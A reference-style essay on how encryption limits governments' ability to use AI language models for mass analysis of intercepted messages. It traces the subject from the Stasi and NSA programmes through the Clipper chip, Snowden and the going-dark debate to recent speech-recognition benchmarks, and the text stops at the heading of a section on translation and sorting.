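# Encryption as a check on AI analysis of private communications

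## Encryption, interception and lawful access

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments have long been able to intercept more messages than their staff had time to read, but AI language models can now do much of that reading. This raises the question of how far encryption still limits what a state can learn about a whole population when reading messages takes little staff time.

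### The path of a message

When Ana sends Ben a message from her phone, it goes to the platform and then from the platform to Ben, though to both of them it seems to go directly. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2025) explains that every message on an online service takes this route. Mobile networks and internet providers carry it on each leg, and any of them could keep a copy.

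If Ana sends an ordinary text message (SMS), no encryption hides it from her phone company or from a government with power over that company.

Most internet services at least encrypt messages in transit. *What Should I Know About Encryption?* (2025), a guide by the US digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), describes how this works. The sender's phone encrypts the message, so the cell tower and the internet provider cannot read it. The company's server decrypts the message, encrypts it again and sends it to the recipient's phone, which decrypts it. The company therefore has a readable copy, and companies often store these copies. Someone tapping the cable cannot read the message, but anyone who can order the company to hand over its copy, or break into its servers, can.

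End-to-end encryption keeps readable copies of messages off the messaging company's servers. Each phone creates its own secret key and keeps it. In outline, Ana's phone scrambles the message using a key that Ben's phone has made public, and only the matching secret key on Ben's phone can unscramble it. The message still passes through the company's servers, but the company can't read it, and neither can a dishonest employee, a hacker or a police force that obtains the company's files.

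The technical guarantee is stronger than "nobody else can read the message". In Knodel and colleagues' definition, roughly stated, an outsider who knows a message's length and has realistic computing power can't guess anything else about its content noticeably better than chance. This includes its first letter and whether a given word appears, as well as its language, topic and mood, which a government would want a machine to sort by. A better language model doesn't help, because the scrambled text contains no usable information about the content beyond its length. The guarantee depends on nobody breaking the underlying mathematics, which is why engineers are moving to post-quantum cryptography, methods designed to resist quantum computers.

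Encryption protects a message only between the endpoints, the two phones where it exists in readable form. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) note in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that encryption can't guarantee what happens to a message once it has arrived. Spyware on the recipient's phone can copy it, and an AI assistant may send it to a company's server for processing. The recipient may also back up their chats to the cloud without encrypting them, or show the message to someone else.

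Many messages are not end-to-end encrypted. Signal, WhatsApp and the newly encrypted version of RCS, the successor to SMS, provide this protection. But EFF's *Communicating With Others* (2024) listed WeChat, Slack and QQ among the services that did not encrypt end to end by default, and Telegram did so only for users who turned it on.

### Content and metadata

End-to-end encryption hides the content of Ana's message but leaves most of its metadata visible to somebody. Metadata is the record of who sent a message to whom, when, from where and how large it was. The messaging company may still log that Ana's account contacted Ben's at 5:12 p.m., and her mobile operator knows roughly where she was.

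Metadata can reveal a lot without the content of a communication. EFF gives the example of a phone company that knows a customer called a suicide prevention hotline from the Golden Gate Bridge, but not what was said. The UK government's *Interception of communications code of practice (accessible)* (2025) describes analysis of bulk data of this kind, which UK law calls secondary data, as the primary way the intelligence services discover and assess threats. This suggests that a state can still learn a lot from communications whose content is encrypted.

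The legal line between content and metadata is less tidy than the everyday one. Under the UK code, content is any part of a communication that reveals something of its meaning, but data that helps a system or service to function counts as "systems data" and can never be content, even if it reveals meaning. The classification matters because metadata is usually easier to get. According to *The Powers*, a guide from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees British surveillance, intercepting content normally needs the approval of a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge in an oversight role. A targeted request for communications data (the "who", "where", "when" and "how") needs that approval only if its purpose is to identify or confirm a journalist's source.

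Governments can also demand more metadata without changing the encryption. In 2021 India introduced rules requiring messaging platforms to be able to trace which user first shared a piece of content. In an earlier version of the same paper on encryption and AI, Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2024) conclude that such tracing does not violate the confidentiality guarantee, since the first sharer's identity is not part of the content.

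### Targeted interception and bulk collection

Targeted interception starts with a subject. In the UK, a targeted warrant may relate to a person, an organisation or a set of premises, and the agency then collects the communications the warrant describes.

Bulk collection gathers the communications of many people who are not individually suspected of anything. A British bulk interception warrant need not name or describe any person or place, and the law sets no limit on the number of messages it can cover. According to the *Interception of communications code of practice*, one warrant could in principle lawfully cover everything that passes along a particular cable. The warrant's main purpose must be to obtain communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. Messages between two people in Britain can still be intercepted, because internet traffic takes unpredictable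 routes.

Official labels for surveillance don't always reflect how many people it affects. The White House's *Executive Order on Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (2022) defines bulk collection as acquiring large quantities of data "without the use of discriminants", such as specific identifiers or search terms. Under that definition, an agency could use a long list of search terms to gather an enormous amount of data without it counting as bulk collection. Similarly, a "thematic" warrant in the UK can cover everyone who visits a particular terrorist website and still count as targeted.

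### From collection to mass analysis

Storing a population's messages and understanding them are separate achievements. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a challenge to British bulk interception, the European Court of Human Rights divided the process into four stages:

1. The agency intercepts communications and keeps some of them.
2. Mostly automated systems search them, using selectors such as an email address or more complex queries.
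3. A human analyst examines the material that the searches pick out.
4. The agency keeps the results, uses them in reports and may share them.

The European Court of Human Rights held that the right to privacy applies at every stage of interception and that the interference grows as the process continues. It rejected the British government's argument that meaningful interference occurred only when communications were selected for examination.

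Language models blur the boundary between automated search and human examination. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then trained further to follow instructions. An operator gives it a message and a request such as "translate this, summarise it in one line, and rate how likely the writer is to attend Saturday's protest", and the model produces an answer. If the message is recorded speech, a related model first converts it to text.

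A keyword search for "square" would flag many harmless messages and miss "usual place, after work". A language model can use the rest of the conversation to work out what "usual place" refers to. It can also get this wrong, and a confident summary of a misread joke is dangerous if an official acts on it. But a model can do a rough version of the analyst's job on every message, before any analyst is involved, and for far less than an analyst's wage. This is mass analysis, which means drawing conclusions from the content of messages across a population. It is usually used for triage, producing a ranking that a small staff can use to decide whom to look at first.

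For *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) interviewed or held focus groups with 14 people, mostly from British government and law enforcement, who disagreed about whether a machine reading private messages intrudes as much as a person reading them. One government lawyer thought it important that a machine could select material without it "being apparent to human consciousness". On that view, automation can reduce intrusion because officials look at fewer innocent people's messages. Others hold that the intrusion lies in collecting, storing and processing the data, whether a person or a machine does the processing.

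The Court of Appeal considered scale in *Bridges*, a 2020 case about live facial recognition in South Wales. It thought the effect on the man who complained was negligible, and that this effect did not carry more weight just because the cameras had scanned many other people too: "It is not a question of simple multiplication." Critics answer that many negligible intrusions can add up to a disproportionate one. The court's approach is at least defensible for deciding one man's complaint, but it is much less help in judging what a state could do with a summary of everybody's conversations, where the number of people is most of the problem. British overseers have started to treat the analysis as something to assess in its own right. In April 2025 the Technology Advisory Panel at IPCO published a guide to judging whether the use of an AI model is proportionate.

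### Lawful access and exceptional access

Lawful access is a government's legally authorised ability to obtain communications or stored data. It includes warrants that make companies hand over messages and permission to search or hack a suspect's phone.

A judge's approval of a wiretap does not guarantee that officials can read the messages. The US Courts report that in 2025 officials encountered encryption in 229 state wiretaps and failed to decipher the messages in 217 of them. They also encountered it in 296 federal wiretaps and failed in 269. The combined failure rate was about 93%.

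One proposed remedy is exceptional access, a built-in way for authorities to read data that otherwise only its owner could decrypt. For example, a company could keep a spare copy of every user's key, or its software could silently add an investigator to a chat. The second design can leave the encryption untouched, since messages are still encrypted in transit and the investigator is one more recipient. EFF therefore argues that "don't break encryption" is too weak a standard for a secure messenger. It wants a guarantee that only the sender and intended recipients can read messages or analyse them to infer their subject.

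### Counting the cost

A simple formula helps to keep these pieces apart. It is this reference's own bookkeeping device and does not come from the literature:

**total cost = fixed cost + number of people × (access cost + reading cost)**

The fixed cost of surveillance is what a government pays once for data centres, software and legal staff, however many people it watches. The access cost is what it pays per person to get messages in readable form, and the reading cost is what it pays per person to understand and sort them. Language models lower the reading cost, while encryption raises the access cost.

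Published figures rarely separate the cost of installing a wiretap from the cost of monitoring the conversations. According to the US Courts, the average American wiretap in 2025 cost $92,963, including both. One wiretap can capture many people's conversations. Still, a million wiretaps at that price would cost about $93 billion, which helps explain why nobody has wiretapped a whole country this way.

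In a hypothetical example, the fixed cost is $100 million. Reading one person's messages costs $1,000 if a human does it and $1 if a machine does. Getting the messages costs $1 per person from a company that holds readable copies, while breaking into a phone costs $10,000.

| People watched | Messages | Reader | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | Readable at the company | Human | $10.1 billion |
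| 10 million | Readable at the company | Language model | $120 million |
| 10 million | End-to-end encrypted | Language model | $100.1 billion |
| 100 | End-to-end encrypted | Language model | $101 million |

When messages are readable, the language model cuts the cost of monitoring by almost 99%. When they are end-to-end encrypted, it makes little difference to the total, because gaining access costs far more than reading. On these numbers, encryption is a serious obstacle to watching everybody but a modest one to watching a few people, since it adds only about $1 million to the cost of watching a hundred suspects.

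Exceptional access lets the government pay once for access that it would otherwise have to pay for person by person. Suppose building it costs $1 billion, after which each person's messages again cost $1 to obtain. Watching ten million people then costs $1.12 billion instead of $100.1 billion. A hacking tool that worked on millions of phones at once would have much the same effect, so the cost of access is not fixed.

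The formula covers only the content of communications, and metadata remains easy to analyse whether or not that content is encrypted. It also leaves out the harm caused by mistakes. Janjeva and colleagues warn that too many false positives can divert investigators from the real culprits. A model that wrongly flags 1% of ten million people produces 100,000 false leads.

Besides money, surveillance has required a number of officials and companies to cooperate. For a British bulk interception warrant, more than one official inside the agency reviews the application, the Secretary of State personally decides to issue the warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner must approve that decision. A telecommunications operator usually has to help carry out the warrant. Trained staff then examine the selected material and record why doing so was necessary and proportionate.

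Monitoring a larger population used to require more analysts, but not necessarily more people to approve it, because one set of signatures can cover a whole cable. Language models can do much of the analysts' work. End-to-end encryption makes more people necessary again, because an operator that holds no keys can't just hand over the text. Either its engineers would have to redesign the product, or the state would need specialists to get into phones. Any of these people might refuse, stall or talk to a journalist, and a larger budget does not reliably prevent that.

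## Up to 2022: states collected more than they could read

For most of the twentieth century, governments could obtain private messages fairly easily. Letters and telegrams travelled in readable form, and the organisations that carried them either belonged to the state or did what it asked. But people had to read the messages, and even East Germany, which had perhaps the largest secret police in the world relative to its population, did not have enough readers.

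### Letters, telegrams and the people who read them

*Staatssicherheit* (Münkel 2015) collects essays on the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, East Germany's secret police. In October 1989 the Stasi had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 inhabitants. In the Soviet Union, there were almost 600 inhabitants for each KGB employee. The Stasi also had about twice as many informers as staff.

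The Stasi-Mediathek, an online collection of Stasi records, describes how the Stasi inspected mail. All post went through 15 sorting offices, where Stasi officers in postal uniforms worked behind closed doors. They checked envelopes against boards of wanted names and addresses and picked out anything that looked suspicious. Couriers took those letters to a Stasi building, where staff steamed them open, copied them and resealed them, usually within 12 hours. Officers also analysed metadata by hand, using a card index of who wrote to whom. The Museum für Kommunikation Frankfurt's *Schaubild Postkontrolle*, a chart of the procedure, lists letters to Western media among the items the Stasi kept.

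So officers sorted the mail by the outside of the envelope. In October 1989 the mail-control service had 2,192 officers, 516 of them at headquarters. According to a thesis written inside the Stasi, in the 1970s one sorter got through 4,000 to 6,000 items a shift, and one evaluator read about 800 a day. Arno Polzin, who wrote the chapter on mail and telephones in Münkel's collection, finds the second figure hard to believe, because the evaluator would have had to read a letter every 36 seconds for eight hours, in all sorts of handwriting, while checking each one against a growing list of criteria.

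The surviving figures are hard to reconcile. In the 1980s the Leipzig office reportedly had machines that could open and reseal up to 1,000 letters a shift. Two evaluators could have read all of those at the thesis's pace, yet the district offices had more than 100 mail officers each on average. The thesis's pace may be exaggerated, or sorting and copying may have taken up most of the labour. Neither explanation changes Polzin's conclusion that the Stasi lacked the staff to run such machines at full capacity everywhere and evaluate the letters they opened.

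Telephone calls were harder to monitor. By the late 1980s the Stasi could in theory have listened to 4,000 domestic calls at once, but the department responsible had only a little over 1,000 employees, who also had to install and maintain the equipment.

Machines reduced the work of opening letters, but people still had to read them. The Stasi's mail service brought in more opening machines from the 1970s, yet its staff still grew by 41.5% between 1979 and 1983. After that, East Germany's financial crisis left the Stasi as a whole little room to expand.

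The law barely limited the Stasi. East Germany's constitutions nominally guaranteed the secrecy of the post, but the matching criminal offence applied only to postal workers, so Stasi officers could not commit it. A shortage of labour protected letters more than the constitution did, but this gave people little comfort because nobody knew whose letters the Stasi had picked. That uncertainty could frighten people into watching their words even though the Stasi did not read most of what they wrote. Many took a click on the phone line or a late letter as a sign of surveillance, often wrongly, and some added greetings to whoever was reading.

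The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government, received copies of most international telegrams leaving the United States under a programme called SHAMROCK. The programme ran from August 1945 to May 1975, and the NSA never got a warrant for any of it. Two companies, RCA Global and ITT World Communications, handed over virtually all their international traffic. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in the mid-1970s, thought SHAMROCK was probably the largest government interception programme ever to affect Americans.

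At first NSA staff sorted the telegrams by hand, from microfilm and paper tape. In the 1960s RCA and ITT moved to magnetic tape, and the NSA began sorting by computer, which let it select the telegrams of people on a "watch list". The agency estimated that its analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month in the programme's last two or three years. At a minute each, that is roughly 2,500 hours a month, or full-time work for about 16 people. Analysts could manage this because telegrams were short and typed, and a computer had already filtered out most of them.

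The NSA had to listen to many phone calls to find a few worth reporting. From 1970 to 1973 it monitored 19 telephone links between the United States and South America, looking for drug deals. Operators at its East Coast station sent fewer than 10% of the intercepted calls to headquarters, which passed on fewer than 10% of those. Less than 1% of the intercepted calls therefore reached the agencies that wanted the intelligence.

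A programme that needed many people had to let them see what it was doing, and some might object. The operators were young military personnel on short tours, and the NSA didn't want to give them the names of American suspects, so in October 1972 it asked the CIA to lend career staff instead. Three months after the CIA started monitoring, its general counsel, Lawrence Houston, warned that the interception might be illegal, and the CIA stopped. The NSA continued without the CIA until June 1973.

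### Keywords and the driftnet

A watch list is a simple form of keyword scanning. A computer compares each message with a list of names, numbers or words and sends the matches to an analyst. This works tolerably well for a phone number, which belongs to one subscriber and has no synonyms, but badly for ideas, which people can express in many ways. Adding more words to the list brings in more irrelevant messages, and requiring several words to appear together misses more of the relevant ones.

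People still have to read the messages a filter wrongly flags. Suppose a government scans 100 million messages a day and its filter wrongly flags one in a thousand. Analysts would then receive 100,000 useless messages a day. Even at the pace claimed in the Stasi thesis, it would take 125 people just to discard them.

The American programmer Phil Zimmermann warned about automated scanning in his 1991 essay *Why I Wrote PGP*. He pointed out that a government had to intercept paper mail and steam it open to read it, and that somebody had to listen to a phone call. Governments therefore did this only when a case seemed important enough, which he compared to catching fish one at a time with a hook and line. A computer could scan everyone's email for interesting words automatically and without anyone noticing, which he wrote was "like driftnet fishing." He expected more powerful computers to make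 the same scanning possible for phone calls.

His answer was PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypted email so that only the recipient could read it. He wanted ordinary people to use it for ordinary messages, for the same reason they put letters in envelopes. If only people with secrets encrypted their email, encrypting would itself look suspicious.

Zimmermann's *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021) describes how PGP, his encryption program, went onto the internet in June 1991 and set off a ten-year struggle over American export controls on strong encryption. Zimmermann became the target of a criminal investigation, which ended in 1996 without charges.

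Zimmermann was right that states could collect private messages in bulk, but in 1991 they could not yet read everything they collected. The Independent's *Network*, a newspaper profile of him, describes computers that search for keywords and alert a human operator, who then investigates. States could therefore read only as much as their operators had time for. Few people used PGP, because it required installing separate software and persuading friends to do the same.

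### The Clipper chip

The US government had its own plan for encryption. According to Monteiro (2026), in *Security Is Not Enough*, a history and critique of the encryption debate, the NSA took alarm when the telephone company AT&T prepared to sell a $1,295 device that encrypted phone calls. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls strongly but keep a way in for the authorities. The method was called key escrow:

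1. The two telephones agreed on a temporary key for the call.
2. Before the conversation started, the chip sent an extra block of data containing that key and the chip's identification number. It locked the temporary key with a key unique to the chip, and locked the block with a "family key" common to all Clipper chips.
3. An investigator with legal authority used the family key to read the identification number.
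4. Two agencies, the standards institute NIST and a division of the Treasury, each held part of that chip's unique key. They released their parts, and the investigator could then decrypt the call.

Adoption was voluntary, but the government hoped to make Clipper the standard by buying it in bulk. The Justice Department alone bought 9,000 of the devices at about $1,000 each.

In 1994 a researcher showed that users could forge the extra block and so keep the encryption while defeating the escrow. The finding made the front page of the *New York Times*, but nobody ever found a flaw that exposed the encrypted calls. Monteiro argues that commercial objections did more to defeat the scheme. Companies didn't want to depend on government-approved chips when software could encrypt almost for free, and foreign customers were unlikely to buy a product if the US government held the keys. More than 50,000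 people signed a petition against it. In 1996 the National Research Council concluded, in a report commissioned by Congress, that American encryption policy was inadequate. Britain also shelved its own escrow plans.

Clipper would not have made mass listening easy, since investigators had to request keys chip by chip. But that requirement was procedural. A later government could have dropped it and kept the chips, and listening to millions of phones would then have taken very little effort.

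### Cost as a legal protection

Lawyers had noticed by then that much privacy depended on nobody making the effort to invade it. Surden (2007) developed this into a theory in *Structural Rights in Privacy*. He argues that people rely on "structural constraints", meaning physical or technological barriers to behaviour, as well as on law, and he disputes the view that law is the main protection for privacy. Some of these constraints are explicit, such as a fence. Others are latent, meaning that an activity is so expensive or slow that few people do it, although nobody designed it that way to protect privacy.

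A latent constraint can have the same effect as a law. If following someone all day takes a whole team of police officers, society hardly needs a rule against following everyone. But new technology can remove such a constraint without a vote, a court case, or anyone noticing that it had protected people. Surden therefore argues that when a cost falls, lawmakers should ask what it used to prevent and consider whether a legal rule should prevent it instead.

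The US Supreme Court took up a similar idea in *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had attached a GPS tracker to a car and followed a suspected drug dealer's movements for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government, but they gave different reasons. The majority relied on the fact that police had physically attached the device. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for four justices, thought the long-term tracking mattered more. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy "were neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Watching a car continuously for four weeks would have required a large team of agents and several vehicles, so police almost never did it, and people had come to expect that it wouldn't happen to them. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that cheap, secret tracking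 evades ordinary checks such as limited police resources.

Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani then estimated the costs behind this argument in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, a 2014 article in the *Yale Law Journal*'s online edition. They estimated that covertly following a suspect by car took five agents and cost about $275 an hour. A GPS tracker cost about $10 an hour if police used it for one day, and 36 cents an hour over 28 days, less than 1/700 of the cost of following by car. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a new technique probably violates people's expectations of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance by a factor of ten or more.

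The rule is rough, because prices fall for many reasons and the factor of ten is arbitrary. A more basic objection is that no legislature ever decided that police work should be slow, and its high costs protected murderers as well as innocent people. The legal scholar Orin Kerr has argued that American courts in practice adjust in both directions, tightening the rules when technology helps the police and loosening them when it helps criminals. By that reasoning, cheap tracking calls for stricter rules, but strong encryption might call for looser ones, and the FBI would soon argue something close to this.

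Still, the theory accounts for a protection that legal safeguards tend to overlook: limited resources keep governments from searching most people. Warrant rules govern whether a particular search is justified, but they have much less bearing on how many searches a government has the resources to carry out.

### What the Snowden documents showed

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the NSA, gave journalists many secret documents about surveillance by the United States and its allies. One NSA presentation included the slogans "Collect it All", "Process it All" and "Know it All". *25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) cites the presentation as an example of how the agencies moved from watching suspects to watching everyone after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

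The agencies got a long way towards collecting everything. Collection had become extremely cheap. *The Key to Ending Mass Surveillance?*, an article in *The Nation* from about 2015, puts the fall in its cost at about a thousandfold. James Ball, who worked on the Snowden files for the *Guardian*, recalls that the ambition to collect everything exceeded the ability to analyse it. In *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (2026), he describes an agency that seemed overwhelmed by its own data.

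In 2016 *The Intercept*, a news site, published a secret British report from the Snowden files. It warned that MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, could collect significantly more than it could exploit, and might miss life-saving intelligence it already had. According to another document, a British interception programme called PRESTON gathered more than five million communications in six months of 2009, and nobody had viewed 97% of them.

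Agencies were already trying to automate some of the listening. In 2015 Dan Froomkin reported in *The Intercept*, also from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had systems that turned speech into rough transcripts. One of them, RHINEHART, dated from 2004. Analysts could search recorded calls for a word, and some called this "Google for Voice". Zimmermann's prediction about phone calls had come true. The documents did not make clear how many calls the NSA processed this way.

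Searchable transcripts let analysts find calls containing a particular word without listening to every call. But as with email, analysts had to know which words to search for, and a person still had to work out what the speakers meant. Computers could process metadata much more easily because it comes in neat fields such as phone numbers, times and places. Agencies could therefore map a whole population's contacts long before they could understand its conversations. The security technologist Bruce Schneier later drew a related distinction between surveillance and spying.

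The best-studied case of mass collection is the NSA's programme for gathering American phone records in bulk, which covered who called whom and when but not what they said. Government officials initially credited NSA surveillance with helping to stop more than 50 terrorist plots. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reported that it had found no case in which the phone-records programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The same month the think tank New America published a study of 225 people accused or convicted of terrorism offences, which found that these records had helped to start at most 1.8% of the cases. Ball notes that the remaining success concerned a donation of $8,500 to the Somali armed group al-Shabab.

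Schneier and Cohn complain that the security agencies have never published a full analysis of what the mass surveillance programmes cost and what they prevented. Both have long opposed these programmes, but their complaint is fair. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law did not authorise the bulk collection of phone records, and Congress ended the programme in its existing form later that year.

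The phone-records case, however, is poor evidence that a lack of readers was the whole problem. The records contained no conversations to read, and computers could analyse them quickly, but they still produced almost nothing useful. New America's researchers thought officials had often failed to understand or share information they already had from ordinary police and intelligence work. Reading more communications faster would not obviously fix that failure.

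Despite that programme's failure, other bulk collection may be useful. David Anderson, then the British government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, examined secret case files in 2016 and concluded that bulk interception had real operational value, including against terrorism and cyber attacks. Outsiders can't check the files, but his team had security clearance and included people chosen for their independence. Together, the two inquiries suggest that bulk powers sometimes help to trace people connected to a known lead, but there is only weak evidence that sifting everybody's data finds unknown attackers.

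### Making collection expensive again

Engineers responded to Snowden's disclosures by trying to make surveillance more expensive. In May 2014 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published RFC 7258, *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack*, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. The RFC defines pervasive monitoring as widespread, covert surveillance that gathers the content or metadata of communications indiscriminately, and calls on protocol designers to treat it like any other technical attack.

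"Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack" leaves motives aside because an intelligence agency with a good reason and a criminal gang exploit the same weaknesses in a protocol. "Mitigating" monitoring, as the paper uses the term, can mean making it significantly more expensive or forcing secret spying more into the open, without necessarily preventing it. An agency that can no longer copy readable traffic from a cable may have to go to the company with a legal order, which at least makes the company's lawyers aware of the surveillance.

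The Nation adds that breaking into devices one by one carries a risk of discovery as well as a cost, so if all traffic were properly encrypted, only high-value targets would be worth the trouble. States would have to go back from bulk collection, which Zimmermann compared to driftnet fishing, to targeting people individually.

Encryption spread quickly. Monteiro cites estimates that TLS, the standard way of encrypting web traffic in transit, covered 40% of internet traffic in 2016 and 80% in 2019. Google decided in 2012 to encrypt the links between its data centres. It sped up the work in June 2013, after the first Snowden reports, and that October the press revealed that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped those links. In 2014 Apple and Google said they would encrypt the data stored on new phones by default, and WhatsApp began to introduce end-to-end encryption, which it extended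 to all its users in 2016.

Encryption became widespread when apps turned it on by default. PGP had offered strong encryption for 20 years, but only to people who went looking for it. WhatsApp's users got it with a routine update, and most probably didn't notice the change.

These measures made different kinds of access harder. TLS prevents someone tapping a cable from reading the traffic, but a government can still obtain many readable copies with one legal order to a website or email company. In 2013 the FBI demanded the private encryption key of Lavabit, the small email service that Snowden had used. It wanted one man's communications, but the key protected the traffic of all Lavabit's customers. The owner eventually handed it over and closed the service. End-to-end encryption has no such master key for a government to demand.

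Metadata stayed largely exposed. Tor, a network that hides who is talking to whom by routing traffic through volunteers' computers, offered some protection, but it was slower and had far fewer users.

### "Going dark" and the "golden age of surveillance"

Police and intelligence officials saw these changes as a loss. In 2011 Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, had warned Congress that investigators were "going dark". In October 2014, a month after Apple's announcement, FBI director James Comey used the same phrase in a speech at the Brookings Institution in Washington. He complained that officials could have a judge's permission to obtain evidence and still be unable to read it. Police with a warrant had always risked finding nothing, but now they might also find a suspect's phone and be unable to open it.

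The dispute reached court after a married couple killed 14 people in a terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI recovered one attacker's work iPhone. His employer, a local government agency, owned the phone and agreed to a search. But the phone could erase its data after too many wrong passcodes, so the FBI couldn't risk trying every combination. A court ordered Apple to write a version of its operating system without this feature and sign it with Apple's cryptographic key so that the phone would accept it.

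Apple refused. It argued that the law did not allow a court to compel a company to help in this way, and that forcing its engineers to write code would violate its right to free speech. The wider worry was that once such software existed, other police forces and governments would ask for it too. The courts never settled the question, because in March 2016 the FBI announced that an outside party had unlocked the phone. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said that unlocking it had cost $900,000.

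That outcome supports both sides to some extent. The FBI had said that it needed Apple's help, but it didn't. Few police departments, however, have $900,000 to spend on a phone. A price that high works well as a limit on mass surveillance, but it also effectively shuts out a county detective investigating a single murder.

Critics of the FBI replied that officials were living in a "golden age for surveillance". Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad had argued this in a 2011 paper for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group. They accepted that investigators would lose some evidence to encryption, but weighed that loss against three things earlier generations of police had never had: location records from mobile phones, detailed records of people's contacts, and large databases about almost everyone. They thought an investigator would be foolish to swap the tools of 2011 for those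 of around 1990.

In 2016 a group convened by Harvard's Berkman Center made a similar argument in *Don't Panic*. The group argued that many companies had a strong reason not to lock themselves out of users' data, because they made their money by analysing it to sell advertising. It also expected that metadata would mostly remain unencrypted and that household devices with cameras and microphones would create new opportunities for surveillance.

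The statistics of the time supported the critics, at least on wiretaps. In 2014 the US Courts counted 25 state and federal wiretaps in which officials encountered encryption. Officials could not get round it in only four of them, compared with 486 in 2025. However, Comey's examples were largely about locked phones, which these figures don't cover. In 2018 the FBI admitted that it had badly overstated how many devices it couldn't open. It had claimed nearly 7,800 for the previous year, but the *Washington Post* reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000.

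The "golden age" reply also has a weakness, because more data in total does not replace a particular missing message. Location records can place a suspect near a murder, but they may not show whether he planned it, and a list of his contacts won't show what he told them. Swire and Ahmad had a stronger case that the state's overall capacity to watch people had grown.

Almost all of this argument was about access. People talked much less about how much labor reading took, because everyone assumed it would always take a lot. A detective in 2016 who obtained a suspect's cloud account might receive ten years of messages and photographs. Search terms would help with some of it, but a person still had to do the reading.

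## From 2023: language models that can read intercepted messages

Bruce Schneier's essay *AI and Mass Spying*, first published in *Slate* in December 2023, argues that governments and companies would soon no longer be limited by a shortage of people to read messages. It distinguishes surveillance, which records where you went, whom you talked to and what you bought, from spying, which finds out what you said. A private detective hired to put someone under surveillance would give you a list of places and contacts. If hired to spy on them, the detective might hide a microphone in their house and report the conversations.

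The internet had already made surveillance cheap, but spying still required a person to listen to a conversation and make sense of it. In the essay, also titled *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, Schneier predicted that language models would take over that job.

His distinction is close to the one between metadata and content, although he counts what people read as surveillance. The claim that labour had limited spying fits the history of unopened letters and unviewed intercepts, but it leaves out access, which encryption limits no matter how many listeners there are. Software had also already done a little of the work through keyword searches, which Schneier calls very primitive in *In conversation* (2024), an interview with the security company Malwarebytes.

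Schneier made a prediction and gave no measurements. Researchers have since measured much of what he described, usually for call centres, translation services or privacy research. Their results apply only approximately to intercepted messages.

### Turning speech into text

An intercepted phone call goes through several steps before an official learns anything from it. Software transcribes the speech and translates it if necessary. A language model sorts the text by topic or risk and summarises it. Other software links the speaker to further accounts and records, and stores everything so officials can ask questions about it in ordinary language. Text messages don't need transcription. Mistakes carry over from step to step, so a name that the transcription gets wrong will probably still be wrong in the summary.

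Models transcribe English well, but their accuracy depends on the speaker. Beck, Beranek and colleagues (2026), in *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues*, recorded 129 hours of role-played customer calls in 14 accents and tested 12 freely downloadable models. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. The best model had an error rate of about 8%. Its rate was about 5% for Australian and general American speakers and about 11% for Scottish and Singaporean ones.

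OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 10.7% when people had cut the recordings into natural segments, and 42.9% when software cut them every 30 seconds. Most of the speakers were in quiet homes, so a tapped call from a moving bus would probably produce more errors.

Speech recognition has improved a lot for the languages it used to handle poorly, but unevenly. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a system from Meta on 1,570 languages. The system got at most 10% of characters wrong in 78% of them, but in only 36% of those with less than ten hours of training recordings. Even at that error rate, many words can be wrong, because one wrong character makes the whole word wrong. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 models on 39 African languages, and the most accurate one typically got 9% of characters wrong but 34% of words.

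Spontaneous speech gives a better idea of what an eavesdropper would face. *AfriVox-v2* (Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji, 2026) tested models on unscripted African recordings, including podcasts and interviews. The best system, made by the researchers' own company, had an average error rate of 24% across 14 languages. Its error rate was about 7% in Swahili and Kinyarwanda, but 35% in Fulani. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had an error rate of 73% in Fulani, which makes a transcript close to useless. The best system also made more errors in sentences that contained names (23%) or numbers (20%), which police would often care about most, than in speech on general topics (16%).

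Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to transcribing speech. Muchai and colleagues ran each model on a single graphics processor, one clip at a time. Parakeet v3, which had an error rate of roughly 9% in the English call-centre test, transcribed speech about 2,180 times faster than real time. The most accurate model for African languages ran at only 7.5 times real time, but a slightly less accurate model from the same family reached 128 times.

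If 50 million people each spend ten minutes a day on the phone, they produce about 8.3 million hours of speech daily. Listening to it all would take more than a million people working eight-hour shifts. At Parakeet's speed, about 160 processors running all day could transcribe it. The model that runs at 128 times the speed of speech would need about 2,700, and the most accurate one about 46,000. Handling many clips at once would reduce the number of processors needed.

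### Translating and sorting

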